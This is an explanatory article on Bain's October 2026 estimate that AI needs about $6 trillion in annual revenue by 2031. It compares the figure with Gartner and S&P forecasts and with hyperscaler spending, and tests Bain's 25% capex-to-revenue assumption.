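# The October 2026 warnings that AI spending far outpaces AI revenue

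## The two articles and the Bain report behind them

AI models run in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips. The companies that build them pay for the chips, buildings and power equipment before they know how much customers will spend on the result. *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (Dina, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Bain & Company that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle could together put $780 billion into such assets in 2026, nearly five times as much as three years earlier. Some of that money goes to things other than AI. On 29 September 2026, Bain published a calculation that AI would have to earn about $6 trillion a year by 2031 if the spending keeps growing. Products already on sale might bring in less than a third of that.

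Two articles brought the calculation to technology readers in the first days of October. On 2 October, Network World, a news site for people who run corporate computer networks, published a short brief titled *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments*. In it, Cooter (2026) asked whether the AI industry will ever earn enough to pay for its data centers. Cooter reported Bain's view that productivity gains from existing AI services will not be enough, so AI companies and the firms that supply their computing will have to create new markets. The brief gives spending of $780 billion in 2026 and $1.5 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by 2031, which would require $6 trillion in annual revenue. Today's consumer and business markets would supply at most $1.8 trillion of that, leaving $4.2 trillion still to find.

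TechRadar, a consumer technology site, followed on 4 October. News sites often give one article several headlines for different places, and TechRadar used three. The most alarming, *Generate $6 trillion in annual revenue or face a major collapse* (Udinmwen, 2026), presents the figure as an ultimatum to the industry and adds that data center costs "are doubling every 12 months". The social media headline is "AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year, creating a huge revenue gap", and the description under it refers to the boom "forcing companies to invent businesses that barely exist today". The page title is the calmest of the three, stating that the buildout requires $6 trillion by 2031 and that productivity gains in business will not cover it.

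Both articles report a single Bain study. Cooter links to the relevant chapter, *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*, in which Quinn (2026) argues that AI must do more than boost productivity to justify the investment. TechRadar tags its article with Bain's name and uses the same figures for the same year. Plenty of other coverage is based on the study too. The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026) is Bloomberg's story on it, and Webindia123's *AI boom will need $6 trillion in annual revenue by 2031* (2026) comes from the Indian news agency ANI. Both appeared on the day Bain released the study. All these articles repeat one estimate, so their agreement is not further evidence that it is right, and an error in Bain's inputs would make them all wrong.

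Quinn's chapter is part of Bain's seventh annual Global Technology Report, according to Business Standard's *Bain* (2026). According to ANI's summary on Webindia123, the report covers not only the cost of data centers but also the revival of chip and hardware companies, the risk that demand for AI memory will make phones and PCs scarcer and more expensive, and how slowly companies turn AI into business results. The report is intended for executives, and the chapter on funding the buildout is one item on its agenda for them.

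### The terms

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment, rather than on running costs such as wages and electricity. A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centers; Bain counts Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Revenue is what customers pay a company over a period, and profit is what remains after subtracting the company's costs. Depreciation is the yearly accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require on the money they put in.

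Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips that will last five years. Its capex is $10 billion in the first year and nothing in the next four, while its depreciation is $2 billion in each of the five. If it sells $5 billion of computing a year and pays $2 billion a year for power and staff, its yearly profit before interest and tax is $1 billion. Investors who require 8% on their $10 billion want $800 million a year, so the purchase is barely worth making. At $4.5 billion of sales, it would not be. Over the five years, the company has to take in well over $20 billion to support $10 billion of chips, because revenue has to cover the power, the staff and the investors' return as well as the hardware. The revenue AI needs is therefore a good deal larger than the amount companies spend on infrastructure, and the dispute is over how much larger.

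### The argument

With those terms in place, Bain's reasoning, which Dina sets out most fully, comes to five steps:

1. Spending on AI infrastructure could reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031. The figure takes in new data centers and computing equipment, plus upgrades to the chips, memory and networking already in place.
2. Capex should run at about 25% of revenue, in line with trends among cloud providers.
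3. AI would therefore need revenue of about $6 trillion a year, since $1.5 trillion is a quarter of $6 trillion.
4. Existing uses of AI could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year by 2031. Consumer subscriptions and advertising account for $200 billion to $400 billion of this, and business uses for the other $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion.
5. At least $4.2 trillion a year must therefore come from new markets, such as AI search, self-driving vehicles, robots and products that nobody has invented yet.

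The $6 trillion and $4.2 trillion figures are calculated correctly, but their inputs could be wrong: a projection of spending five years out, a ratio borrowed from an older business, and an estimate of what today's products will earn in 2031. The $4.2 trillion is also the low estimate of the gap. Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031* points out that the gap widens to $4.8 trillion if existing uses earn only $1.2 trillion.

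New markets have to supply $4.2 trillion only if spending does climb to $1.5 trillion a year. Under the same 25% rule, revenue of $1.8 trillion would support capex of $450 billion a year, well under the $780 billion that the five hyperscalers may spend in 2026 alone. This comparison is rough, because those companies also have large revenues from outside AI. If Bain's premises are right, either AI opens up enormous new markets by 2031 or companies end up spending much less than $1.5 trillion a year on infrastructure.

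Bain's analysts emphasize the new markets. "The economics of AI infrastructure demand trillions in new revenue beyond productivity gains," said David Crawford, chairman of the firm's global technology practice, in a statement that Dina quotes. The analysts see the risk in the timing. *Here's how AI could pay for itself* (Kobie, 2026) quotes them as writing that companies are building "ahead of the demand curve", and that "the question is whether the applications arrive in time to pay for it".

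Bain had made much the same argument a year before, with smaller numbers. Bain's *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) put the necessary investment at $500 billion a year and the annual revenue needed to support it at $2 trillion, the same one-to-four ratio. The press release, Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025), gave 2030 as the target year and a shortfall of $800 billion. In twelve months, Bain's estimate of the required revenue tripled and its estimate of the shortfall grew more than fivefold.

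Since the ratio didn't change, the whole rise in required revenue comes from higher spending. Some of that increase probably reflects a wider definition, because the 2025 figure covered new data centers and the 2026 figure adds upgrades to old ones. The two shortfalls are harder to compare. In 2025 Bain's analysts asked how much money companies could free up by moving all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud and reinvesting what AI saved them. In 2026 they asked what AI products would sell for. Bain used the same rule in both years and the required revenue still tripled, so the figure is probably a better guide to current spending plans than to conditions in 2031.

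### The headlines and the study

According to Bain, if AI spending reaches $1.5 trillion and a healthy AI industry looks like today's cloud industry, revenue has to be about $6 trillion. Open Magazine is one of the few outlets to explain that this is the revenue the investment would require, not a forecast of what the industry will earn. Bain doesn't predict that the industry will fall short, either. Several of the headlines and descriptions miss this distinction in different ways.

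The $6 trillion is what customers would have to pay every year, and three quarters of it would go to electricity, staff, research, marketing, taxes and profit rather than capex. Bain projects total spending of $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion on new data center capacity by 2030, according to Dina, so a single year of the required revenue would be about as large as the bill for the whole buildout. Bain's own verb, "fund", therefore fits better than the "pay off" in Network World's headline, which makes most people think of a loan that ends once it is repaid.

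TechRadar's "major collapse" departs further from the study. Quinn summarizes the chapter as a call for AI to "unlock new sources of growth and value", and neither Cooter nor ANI mentions a collapse in describing it. Bain was blunter about the dangers in its 2025 chapter, warning that a company that builds for growth could be left with "catastrophic" amounts of idle power and computing capacity if that growth slows. For the field as a whole, it said that without new revenue, progress could slow and only players with adequate public funding might remain. That would be bad for investors, but it is less severe than "generate $6 trillion or collapse". Kobie, working from the same 2026 material three days before TechRadar, read Bain as arguing, with caveats, that AI can cover its costs.

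TechRadar's "every 12 months" is the fast end of a range. The report, using data from the research group Epoch AI, gives a range of about 12 to 16 months for the largest AI data centers to double in size and cost. Over five years, a cost multiplies by 32 if it doubles every 12 months, but by only about 13 if it doubles every 16 months. Bain's examples, which Kobie lists, imply that costs grow even more slowly. Meta's Prometheus site cost about $24 billion in 2025, and Bain expects the giant site of 2030 to cost $200 billion, a doubling roughly every 20 months. These rates are all for the largest individual sites. Total spending grows much more slowly, and Kobie notes that $1.5 trillion in 2031 is only about double what the five hyperscalers may spend in 2026.

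Both articles can also mislead readers about dates. Network World's headline gives no year for the $6 trillion, so readers may well compare it with what AI earns now. The description that search engines show for Open Magazine's article wrongly refers to "today's $1.2–$1.8 trillion in AI revenue". That range is Bain's projection of what today's kinds of product could earn in 2031, and the $6 trillion is also a figure for 2031.

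Jassem (2026), in a chart subheading in *Just how big is $6 trillion?*, writes that AI companies would need revenues larger than any national economy except those of the United States and China. The comparison gives a sense of size but little more, because a country's gross domestic product counts only the value its producers add, while a company's revenue also includes what it passes on to its suppliers. So $6 trillion of AI revenue would not be $6 trillion of new output. According to Bain's analysts, funding the buildout sustainably would mean adding about 1% to the annual growth rate of the world economy.

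Bain also has a commercial interest in the subject, because the advice it sells to companies includes how to adopt AI. In the introduction to Bain's *Technology Report 2026* (2026), Crawford tells executives that the contest is now over "who can put AI to work fastest and most effectively", and the 2025 chapter on computing demand ends with the line "Ready to talk?" Three weeks before the $6 trillion figure came out, Bain announced in *AI puts $4.7 trillion of profits at stake* (2026) that 75% of the opportunity and disruption from AI lies beyond productivity gains, which is close to the conclusion Quinn draws from the data center numbers.

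This interest is more relevant to how Bain's analysts interpret the gap than to the $6 trillion figure itself. Consultants would get more work if companies rushed to create new AI businesses than if the hyperscalers cut their budgets. The interest would not obviously inflate the figure, since a gap that looked hopeless might put clients off AI altogether.

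## What the $1.5 trillion counts, and whether spending will reach it

Bain's result is very sensitive to its spending projection of $1.5 trillion a year. Under the 25% rule, raising or lowering that projection by $100 billion raises or lowers the required revenue by $400 billion.

The $1.5 trillion is worldwide spending in 2031 alone, both on new data centers and computing capacity and on upgrades to installed equipment. Upgrades will probably take a growing share of that spending, because by 2031 companies will have to replace many of the chips they are buying now. Spending could therefore reach $1.5 trillion even if 2031 is not a record year for construction.

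Bain says spending could reach $1.5 trillion, and The National writes "as much as" $1.5 trillion in a photo caption, which would make the figure the top of a range. If so, the $6 trillion is also the top of a range, and the $4.2 trillion gap comes from pairing a high spending figure with a high revenue figure.

### Similar numbers that count other things

Several other figures close to $1.5 trillion are in circulation, most of them for 2025 or 2026. The most confusing comes from the technology research firm Gartner, which puts worldwide spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at $1.563 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026). In November 2026 Gartner projected that this spending would rise 53% to $2.4 trillion in 2027. At face value, the 2026 figure means that spending has already passed the level Bain projects for 2031.

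But Gartner counts a good deal that Bain does not. Gartner (2026) said in May that its infrastructure category includes servers built for AI, networking, AI chips, computing that customers rent, and "devices", which appear to be phones and PCs with AI features. An older, more detailed table from Gartner (2025) put AI smartphones at $298 billion and AI PCs at $90 billion in 2025. With servers, chips and rented computing, the hardware total for that year is $884 billion, or $495 billion without the phones and PCs. Gartner's May 2026 figure for infrastructure spending in 2025 is $976 billion, which is hard to reach without phones and PCs, so the category probably still includes them.

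Gartner may also count some equipment twice. Its 2025 table lists AI chips separately from the servers that contain them. If the chip line includes processors that server makers buy, the same processor is counted once when the chip company sells it and again in the price of the finished server. Rented computing raises a similar problem because a cloud company buys a server and then collects rent on it, but Gartner (2026) expects only $42 billion of such rentals in 2026.

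In September 2025 Gartner expected phones and PCs to make up $538 billion of AI spending in 2026. Subtracting that from the $1.563 trillion total leaves about $1 trillion, and subtracting the separately listed chips, another $268 billion, leaves about $760 billion. Both deductions come from a forecast 14 months older than the total, so they could easily be off by $100 billion or more. Gartner's listed components also leave out data center buildings, which Bain includes. Allowing for those, AI infrastructure spending in Bain's sense is probably around $1 trillion in 2026.

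Gartner's figure for all AI spending is larger still. Kitson (2026), in *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*, puts it at $2.7 trillion for 2026, and Gartner's November forecast for 2027 is $4.05 trillion. *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (IT之家, 2026) includes the full table. Besides infrastructure, the 2026 total contains $576 billion of AI services, such as consulting and integration work, and $458 billion of software. Much of this is money that customers pay for AI products and advice, so it belongs with revenue in Bain's comparison. Gartner's $2.7 trillion therefore combines sales with construction costs and is not directly comparable to Bain's $6 trillion, which measures required sales.

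Gartner also used the $1.5 trillion figure in a September 2025 headline, for all AI spending in 2025, including phones and consulting. A later TechRadar article gives $1.5 trillion as the cost of AI infrastructure so far, which is a total over several years rather than a yearly rate.

Other firms count far less than Gartner. S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) puts the AI infrastructure market at $337 billion in 2025, about a third of Gartner's figure for that year. S&P's research unit tracks sales of AI chips, storage, networking and security tools, and expects the market to pass $1 trillion a year by the end of the decade. Since estimates differ this much even for a past year, a forecast for 2031 means little without a definition of what it counts.

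| Amount | Year | Source | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $337 billion | 2025 | S&P Global | Sales of AI chips, storage, networking and security tools |
| $780 billion | 2026 | Bain | All capex of five hyperscalers, including some unrelated to AI |
| $1.5 trillion | 2025 | Gartner | All AI spending, as Gartner counted it in September 2025 |
| $1.5 trillion | 2031 | Bain | New data centers and computing capacity worldwide, plus upgrades |
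| $1.563 trillion | 2026 | EconoTimes, from Gartner | AI servers, chips, networking, rented computing and devices |
| $2.7 trillion | 2026 | Kitson, from Gartner | Infrastructure as above, plus services, software and models |

### From $780 billion to $1.5 trillion

The five hyperscalers' capex rose nearly fivefold over three years, to an estimated $780 billion in 2026, or about 70% a year. Reaching $1.5 trillion by 2031 would take growth of only about 14% a year. At 70% a year, the five companies would pass $1.5 trillion in 2028 and spend about $11 trillion in 2031, which nobody expects. Even at half that rate, they would pass $1.5 trillion in 2029.

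Bain assumes that spending growth will slow in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Over the past three years the five companies have added roughly $200 billion a year to their annual capex, while the path to $1.5 trillion adds about $145 billion a year. The common description of spending "racing" toward $1.5 trillion is therefore somewhat misleading.

The comparison is flawed because the two figures cover different spending. The $780 billion is all of the five companies' capex, including non-AI items such as Amazon's warehouses. The $1.5 trillion is for AI only, but it also includes spending by every other builder, such as smaller cloud companies, AI developers with their own sites, and firms outside the United States. Removing the warehouses from the $780 billion would lower the starting point and raise the growth rate that Bain's projection requires, while adding the other builders'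 spending would have the opposite effect.

The other builders probably matter more. Forrester's *Global Technology Spending Will Grow A Record 7.8% In 2026* puts hyperscalers' share of AI infrastructure capex between 2025 and 2028 at almost half. If three quarters of the $780 billion goes to AI, and this is half of the world total, AI infrastructure spending would be about $1.2 trillion in 2026 and would need to grow less than 5% a year to reach $1.5 trillion in 2031. The three-quarters share is an assumption, and Forrester's hyperscalers may not be the same five companies as Bain's. Starting from the $1 trillion suggested by Gartner's numbers, the required growth is about 8% a year. On either estimate, 14% overstates the required growth.

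Gartner's forecast for 2027 also suggests that spending could reach $1.5 trillion. *全球IT支出明年首破7万亿美元* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that in October Gartner expected spending on data center systems to rise 55.5% in 2027, to $1.366 trillion, which implies about $880 billion in 2026. The forecast lists devices separately, so this figure excludes phones and PCs, but it includes equipment for ordinary data centers as well as AI ones. If the forecast is right and the categories are roughly comparable, spending in 2027 will be within 10% of Bain's figure for 2031 and would then need to grow about 2.4% a year to reach it.

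So either Gartner's forecast for next year is too high, or Bain's for 2031 is too low, or both are right and spending goes nearly flat after 2027. Flat spending is plausible because part of the current increase comes from higher prices. Gartner says that demand from data centers has more than doubled the price of memory in twelve months, and that makers of servers, storage and networking equipment are passing on the cost. It expects this inflation to last through 2027, after which hardware prices should settle. Companies could then keep adding computing power at a steady pace without raising their budgets much.

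### Bain's gigawatt model

Dina also reports that in Bain's model, companies spend $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion on nearly 150 gigawatts of new data center capacity by 2030, which would almost triple the world's capacity in five years. The industry measures capacity by the electrical power data centers can draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Bain's range works out to about $33 billion to $43 billion per gigawatt. Over five years it averages $1 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year, so $1.5 trillion in 2031 would be only modestly above that average, particularly as the 2031 figure includes upgrades. The model is also consistent with the 14% growth rate worked out above. Spending that starts at $780 billion in 2026 and grows at that rate adds up to about $5.2 trillion by the end of 2030, near the bottom of Bain's range. Reaching the top of the range means starting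 from a higher base and growing more slowly.

The cost per gigawatt fits less well with Bain's own examples. According to 金融界's *贝恩最新研究：AI基建狂潮须6万亿美元年收入托底* (2026), a Chinese account of the chapter, the leading sites, including Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, are now approaching 1 gigawatt. Bain expects many data centers to approach 2 gigawatts by 2027 and the largest campus to reach 9 gigawatts by the end of 2030. If that campus is the $200 billion site in Kobie's account, it would cost about $22 billion per gigawatt. Prometheus, at $24 billion in total, would cost slightly more per gigawatt. At those prices, 150 gigawatts would cost around $3.5 trillion instead of $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion.

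The numbers may differ because the largest sites cost less per gigawatt than small ones, or because the $24 billion was for a site still well short of a full gigawatt. The model may also include spending that a single site's budget leaves out, such as power supply. If the model's cost per gigawatt is a third too high, it would overstate the spending by a third and would overstate the required revenue as well.

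Bain's estimate of the cost per gigawatt has risen. The $500 billion a year in the 2025 edition of its *Technology Report* adds up to $2.5 trillion over five years. That spending was meant to meet worldwide demand for 200 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Even on the generous assumption that half of that capacity already existed, each new gigawatt would cost $25 billion. The lowest figure in the 2026 model is a third higher. A good part of the tripling in Bain's spending estimate may therefore come from a higher cost per gigawatt, since the number of gigawatts does not seem to have risen much, if at all.

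The tripling of the world's capacity is harder to believe than the cost. The *Global Data Center Report (2026)*, from an industry body called the International Data Center Authority (IDCA), puts the world's data centers at 67.7 gigawatts, up 36% in two years. That is about 9 gigawatts a year, while Bain's model requires about 30. IDCA seems to measure the power that data centers draw, which is less than their capacity and lags behind new construction, so the acceleration needed would be smaller than these numbers suggest, though still large.

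### Shortages of power, chips and workers

Evidence from construction sites suggests that builders are struggling to keep up with the plans. The Russian technology site ServerNews, in *К 2031 году ИИ-индустрия должна приносить $6 трлн ежегодно* (2026), cites findings by the investment bank Jefferies that companies were building only half of the capacity planned in the United States for 2026, and that work had not begun on 80% of projects due to open in 2028. A separate Jefferies report concluded that limits on chip production would hold back data center openings in the next few years. Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, summarizes research by Synergy Research, JLL and the Uptime Institute, which shows construction still accelerating despite constraints on power, workers and local consent.

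The Jefferies numbers seriously weaken the case for a model that triples capacity by 2030, since the United States accounts for 43% of the world's data center consumption by IDCA's count, but they somewhat overstate the shortfall. Developers commonly announce more sites than they expect to build, partly to hold a place in the grid connection queue, so some of the missing projects were never likely to be built. A site that has not broken ground two years before its planned opening may also open in 2029 or 2030 instead. Such delays would cut spending in 2027 and 2028 but could raise it in 2031.

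These limits also constrain the gigawatts built more than the dollars spent, and Bain's $6 trillion depends on the dollars. If the industry built only half of the 150 gigawatts at the same cost per gigawatt, it would spend $2.5 trillion to $3.3 trillion over five years, or $500 billion to $650 billion a year. The five hyperscalers alone may spend more than that in 2026, although some of that spending may be unrelated to AI. The physical limits could hold total spending that low only if the companies cut their budgets substantially from today's level.

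So far, memory shortages have pushed spending up, because companies that can't get enough memory bid against each other and pay more for the same chips. Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock, quoted by Kitson, said that demand for AI infrastructure "is hardly affected by price increases related to memory". If buyers don't cut back when prices rise, higher prices mean higher spending. Gartner gives this "memflation" as one reason it expects spending on AI servers to grow from $528 billion in 2026 to $957 billion in 2027.

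Scarcity can't drive spending up indefinitely. A company that has chips but no electricity to run them will eventually stop ordering more, and shortages of power equipment or grid connections take longer to ease than a shortage of memory. My rough reading is that physical limits make 150 gigawatts by 2030 unlikely but leave $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 quite possible.

### Forecasts that keep rising

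Recent forecasts of AI spending have mostly turned out too low. In September 2025 Gartner expected companies to spend $330 billion on AI servers in 2026. By November 2026 it had raised that forecast by 60%, to $528 billion. Over the same period, its forecast for all AI spending in 2026 rose from $2.0 trillion to $2.5 trillion and then to $2.7 trillion. Some of the increase in the total reflects changes to the categories, such as the consumer agents and assistants Gartner added in September 2026, but those are minor items.

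Gartner raised its forecast for 2027 more sharply, from $1.89 trillion of infrastructure spending in May 2026 to $2.40 trillion six months later. The increase of about $500 billion is as much as Bain estimated in 2025 that the whole industry would need to invest each year. Lovelock said in May that spending on AI servers would triple over five years, and by November Gartner expected it to rise by 81% in a single year.

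S&P Global's researchers also raised their forecast in May, after the 2025 results beat expectations. The research firm Omdia, which ServerNews also cites, expects spending of $1.6 trillion by 2030, slightly more than Bain's figure and a year sooner. This record suggests that $1.5 trillion in 2031 is more likely to be too low than too high if conditions stay as they are. But the agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because all these firms follow the same orders and company budgets. If a few hyperscalers changed their plans, every forecast would be wrong.

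Spending can also exceed what demand justifies. Gartner, which expects more spending than Bain does, has been warning about this while raising its forecasts. In October 2026 it put the AI infrastructure spending at risk of impairment by the end of 2030 at over $3.5 trillion, meaning that the owners might have to write down the value of what they bought. Gartner also estimates that data center owners will fall trillions of dollars short of the revenue they need, according to EconoTimes.

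Gartner offers a partial explanation for why companies might build too much. It argues that AI infrastructure is changing from a supporting technology into an investment asset, with private investors adding to what hyperscalers spend themselves. An investor who expects data centers to gain value may fund one before any customer has signed up to use it. Spending can then outpace sales for as long as investors are willing to fund it.

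### Spending depends on expected revenue

Companies build data centers because they expect to sell the computing, so their spending depends on AI sales. Bain's calculation compares projected spending with projected revenue as if the two were independent. Companies will build more if sales exceed expectations, as they have been doing, but if sales disappoint, they will order fewer chips and spending won't reach $1.5 trillion.

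This makes some combinations of Bain's numbers much less likely than others. At the widest gap, $4.8 trillion, companies would be spending more on infrastructure than the identified uses of AI bring in. Boards and lenders probably wouldn't agree to that unless new markets were already growing fast, in which case the gap would be closing.

The companies should also see a shortage of new revenue well before 2031, in time to change their plans for that year. If capex grows 14% a year from $780 billion, it passes $1 trillion in 2028, and Bain's rule would then call for about $4 trillion of revenue. That is more than twice what Bain expects existing uses to earn in 2031.

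It is less clear how quickly they would respond. A company orders chips and signs power contracts long before it knows what it will sell, so capex can stay high for a year or more after revenue disappoints. Competition slows the response further. Bain describes the hyperscalers as in an accelerating arms race, according to 金融界. In an arms race, each company looks at its rivals' budgets as well as its own sales. An executive may decide that owning idle data centers for two years is a smaller risk than having none when demand arrives. If all five companies reason this way, spending could keep rising after revenue stops supporting it, and the eventual cut would be deeper.

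## How $1.5 trillion of spending becomes $6 trillion of required revenue

Bain gets from spending to revenue with a single division. It uses capital intensity, which is capital expenditure in a year divided by revenue in the same year:

required revenue = yearly capex ÷ capital intensity

Dividing capex of $1.5 trillion by a capital intensity of 25% gives required revenue of $6 trillion. The formula has no other inputs, so the 25% has to account for how long chips last, what electricity costs and what return investors want.

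Small changes in that ratio move the result by trillions of dollars. The gaps below assume that existing uses of AI earn $1.8 trillion in 2031, the top of Bain's range.

| Capital intensity | Required revenue | Revenue gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | $12.5 trillion | $10.7 trillion |
| 20% | $7.5 trillion | $5.7 trillion |
| 25% | $6 trillion | $4.2 trillion |
| 30% | $5 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
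| 40% | $3.8 trillion | $2 trillion |
| 50% | $3 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

The gap is even more sensitive to this ratio than the required revenue is, because the $1.8 trillion stays the same. Going from 25% to 50% halves the required revenue but cuts the gap by about 70%. The gap closes only if companies put 83% of their sales into infrastructure, which no industry can do for long. So if spending does reach $1.5 trillion, revenue from existing uses falls short at any realistic ratio, but the size of the shortfall depends heavily on Bain's choice of 25%.

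### Where the 25% comes from

Bain says little about why it chose the 25% ratio. Its 2025 chapter used the same ratio and referred to "sustainable ratios of capex to revenue for cloud service providers" without naming the providers or the years. In 2026 Bain justifies it by trends among cloud providers. 金融界 reports that Bain considers 25% ambitious but still reasonable given those trends, a detail the English-language coverage leaves out.

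As a check, the table divides the cash each of the five hyperscalers spent on property and equipment by its revenue, using figures from their annual reports. The figures are for fiscal years, which end in May for Oracle and June for Microsoft. They omit equipment that the companies lease, so the true ratios are somewhat higher.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 9% | 13% | 18% |
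| Google (Alphabet) | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 18% | 23% |
| Oracle | 17% | 13% | 37% |
| Meta | 20% | 23% | 35% |
| All five together | 12% | 15% | 23% |

The ratio for 2026 will be much higher. If the five companies' combined revenue grows by a fifth, to about $2 trillion, the $780 billion of capex that Bain expects would be 39% of it. Bain's 25% is about twice the 2023 ratio, close to the 2025 ratio and far below the 2026 ratio. Spending of $1.5 trillion would require more than $12 trillion of revenue at the 2023 ratio and less than $4 trillion at the 2026 ratio.

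Company-wide ratios are a poor guide to cloud computing, because most of Amazon's revenue comes from retail and Meta mainly sells advertising. Amazon's annual reports allow a closer comparison because they break down capital spending by business. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), added property and equipment worth about 35% of its revenue in 2021 and 2022, 27% in 2023 and roughly half in 2024. At the 27% to 35% seen before the AI boom took hold, $1.5 trillion of spending would require $4.3 trillion to $5.6 trillion of revenue. AWS is only one company, but it is the largest cloud provider, and its record suggests that 25% is slightly too low for a cloud business growing at a healthy rate.

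It is also unclear whose revenue the ratio refers to. Cooter describes it as hyperscalers' capex relative to revenue, while Dina describes it as capital spending relative to the whole industry's revenue. Suppose a customer pays an AI developer such as OpenAI $100, and the developer pays a cloud company $50 of it for computing. If the cloud company spends 25% of its revenue on capex, that is $12.50, or 12.5% of what the customer paid. At that rate, supporting $1.5 trillion of capex would take $12 trillion of customer spending. Bain applies a cloud company's ratio to the whole AI market, which is right only if data center owners collect nearly everything that customers pay. That is nearly the case when Google sells its own AI products from its own data centers, but not when a developer rents its computing.

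### Whether a higher ratio would be healthy

An optimist could say that Bain's ratio is too strict. Companies building a new kind of infrastructure have to pay for it before it earns anything, so their capex is bound to be high relative to revenue for a while.

Depreciation lags behind capex when spending is growing quickly. Suppose a company buys equipment with a five-year life and increases its purchases by 70% a year, roughly the hyperscalers' recent pace. Its depreciation in any year is only about 45% of that year's capex, because most of its equipment is new and its older purchases were small. If capex is 40% of revenue, depreciation takes a manageable 18% of revenue. Once purchases stop growing, depreciation catches up with capex and, at the same ratio of capex to revenue, would take 40% of revenue.

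This is a good defense of the hyperscalers' ratio in 2026, but it doesn't apply to 2031. Bain's path implies that spending grows by 14% a year or less by then, which would make depreciation at least 78% of capex. Much of the $1.5 trillion would replace old equipment, and companies couldn't expect growth to reduce that cost. If the ratio were 50% in 2031, the industry would spend half of its $3 trillion in revenue on infrastructure, and the other half would have to cover every other cost and the investors' return.

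The hyperscalers put more than half of the cash from their operations into capex in both 2023 and 2024 (KPMG, 2025). The rest is free cash flow, which companies use to pay dividends, buy back shares and repay debt. *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026), published in March 2026, estimated that Alphabet's free cash flow might fall from $73 billion to about $8 billion in 2026. Amazon's had already shrunk to $11 billion over the previous twelve months, and the company planned $200 billion of capex. These numbers suggest that a ratio of about 40% is close to the most the companies can finance without borrowing more or selling shares, even with the profits from advertising, retail and ordinary software. The ratio for AI alone is much higher, because most of the hyperscalers' revenue comes from those other businesses.

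Using the current ratio of capex to revenue would also be circular. That ratio is high today partly because AI revenue has not caught up with spending. If Bain divided the industry's current capex by it, the result would be the industry's current revenue, and there could never be a gap. A test of whether revenue is sufficient needs a ratio from a business whose revenue already covers its costs. For 2031, a range of 25% to 35% seems defensible, which puts the required revenue at $4.3 trillion to $6 trillion. Bain's $6 trillion is at the top of that range.

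### What the investment has to earn back

The 25% rule doesn't show whether investors will get their money back, because it leaves out how long chips last and what return investors want. It would give $6 trillion whether chips lasted two years or twenty, and whether investors wanted a 5% return or a 20% one.

KPMG suggests a simple version of the calculation for a single purchase. Developers usually measure and sell AI output in tokens, which are small chunks of text. A company subtracts the cost of producing a token from the price it charges for one, then multiplies that margin by the number of tokens it expects to serve and by the share of the time its equipment is busy. The purchase makes sense if, even under pessimistic assumptions, the total over the equipment's life exceeds the purchase price plus the fixed running costs.

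For the industry as a whole, a standard formula gives the level yearly payment that recovers an investment along with a return:

yearly payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the required return and n is the useful life in years. If companies spend $1.5 trillion every year on equipment that lasts five years, and investors require a 10% return, the formula shows that each year's purchases must bring in 26.4% of their cost, or about $396 billion, every year for five years. After five years of this spending, five years' worth of equipment is in service, and together it must bring in about $1.98 trillion a year. Of that, $1.5 trillion recovers the cost of the equipment and about $480 billion is the investors' return.

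The industry has to cover the $1.98 trillion from the revenue left after running costs such as electricity, staff, research and marketing. If 33% of revenue is left, it needs $6 trillion in revenue. It would need about $4 trillion if 50% were left, and $7.9 trillion if only 25% were left. The return investors require matters less than this margin. Raising that return from 10% to 15% increases the $1.98 trillion to $2.24 trillion, or 37% of $6 trillion.

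For the AI market as a whole, 33% is a reasonable guess. A mature cloud company can comfortably beat it, since AWS kept about 37% of its revenue as operating profit in 2024, even after subtracting depreciation. But the $6 trillion in customer payments must also cover the costs of developers with large research budgets and software firms with large sales teams. The repayment method therefore roughly supports Bain's answer for the long run, but not quite for 2031.

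The industry would need less than $6 trillion of revenue in 2031, because spending would only just have reached $1.5 trillion and the equipment bought in earlier years cost less. If capex grows 14% a year from $780 billion, purchases from 2027 to 2031 add up to about $5.9 trillion and must return $1.55 trillion in 2031. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), an analysis from the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, starts from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's chip sales and reaches a similar $1.6 trillion of capex in 2031, but with spending rising faster in the early years. Its figures imply about $6.8 trillion of purchases over the same five years and a required return of $1.8 trillion. With 33% of revenue left after running costs, the industry would need $4.7 trillion to $5.5 trillion of revenue in 2031. It would need $6 trillion by about 2035 if spending stayed at $1.5 trillion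 until then.

The example also assumes that everything wears out in five years. Lee and Greenbaum say companies typically depreciate data center buildings over about 20 years and power infrastructure over 25 or more. Under their cost assumptions for chips, buildings and power, chips and the servers around them make up about 60% of the total. If the other 40% lasts 20 years, five years of spending at $1.5 trillion must return about $1.54 trillion a year instead of $1.98 trillion. The lower figure depends on the buildings staying useful. According to Lee and Greenbaum, developers are finding that some data centers designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next generation of chips. If buildings need costly refits after five years, the required return will be closer to $1.98 trillion.

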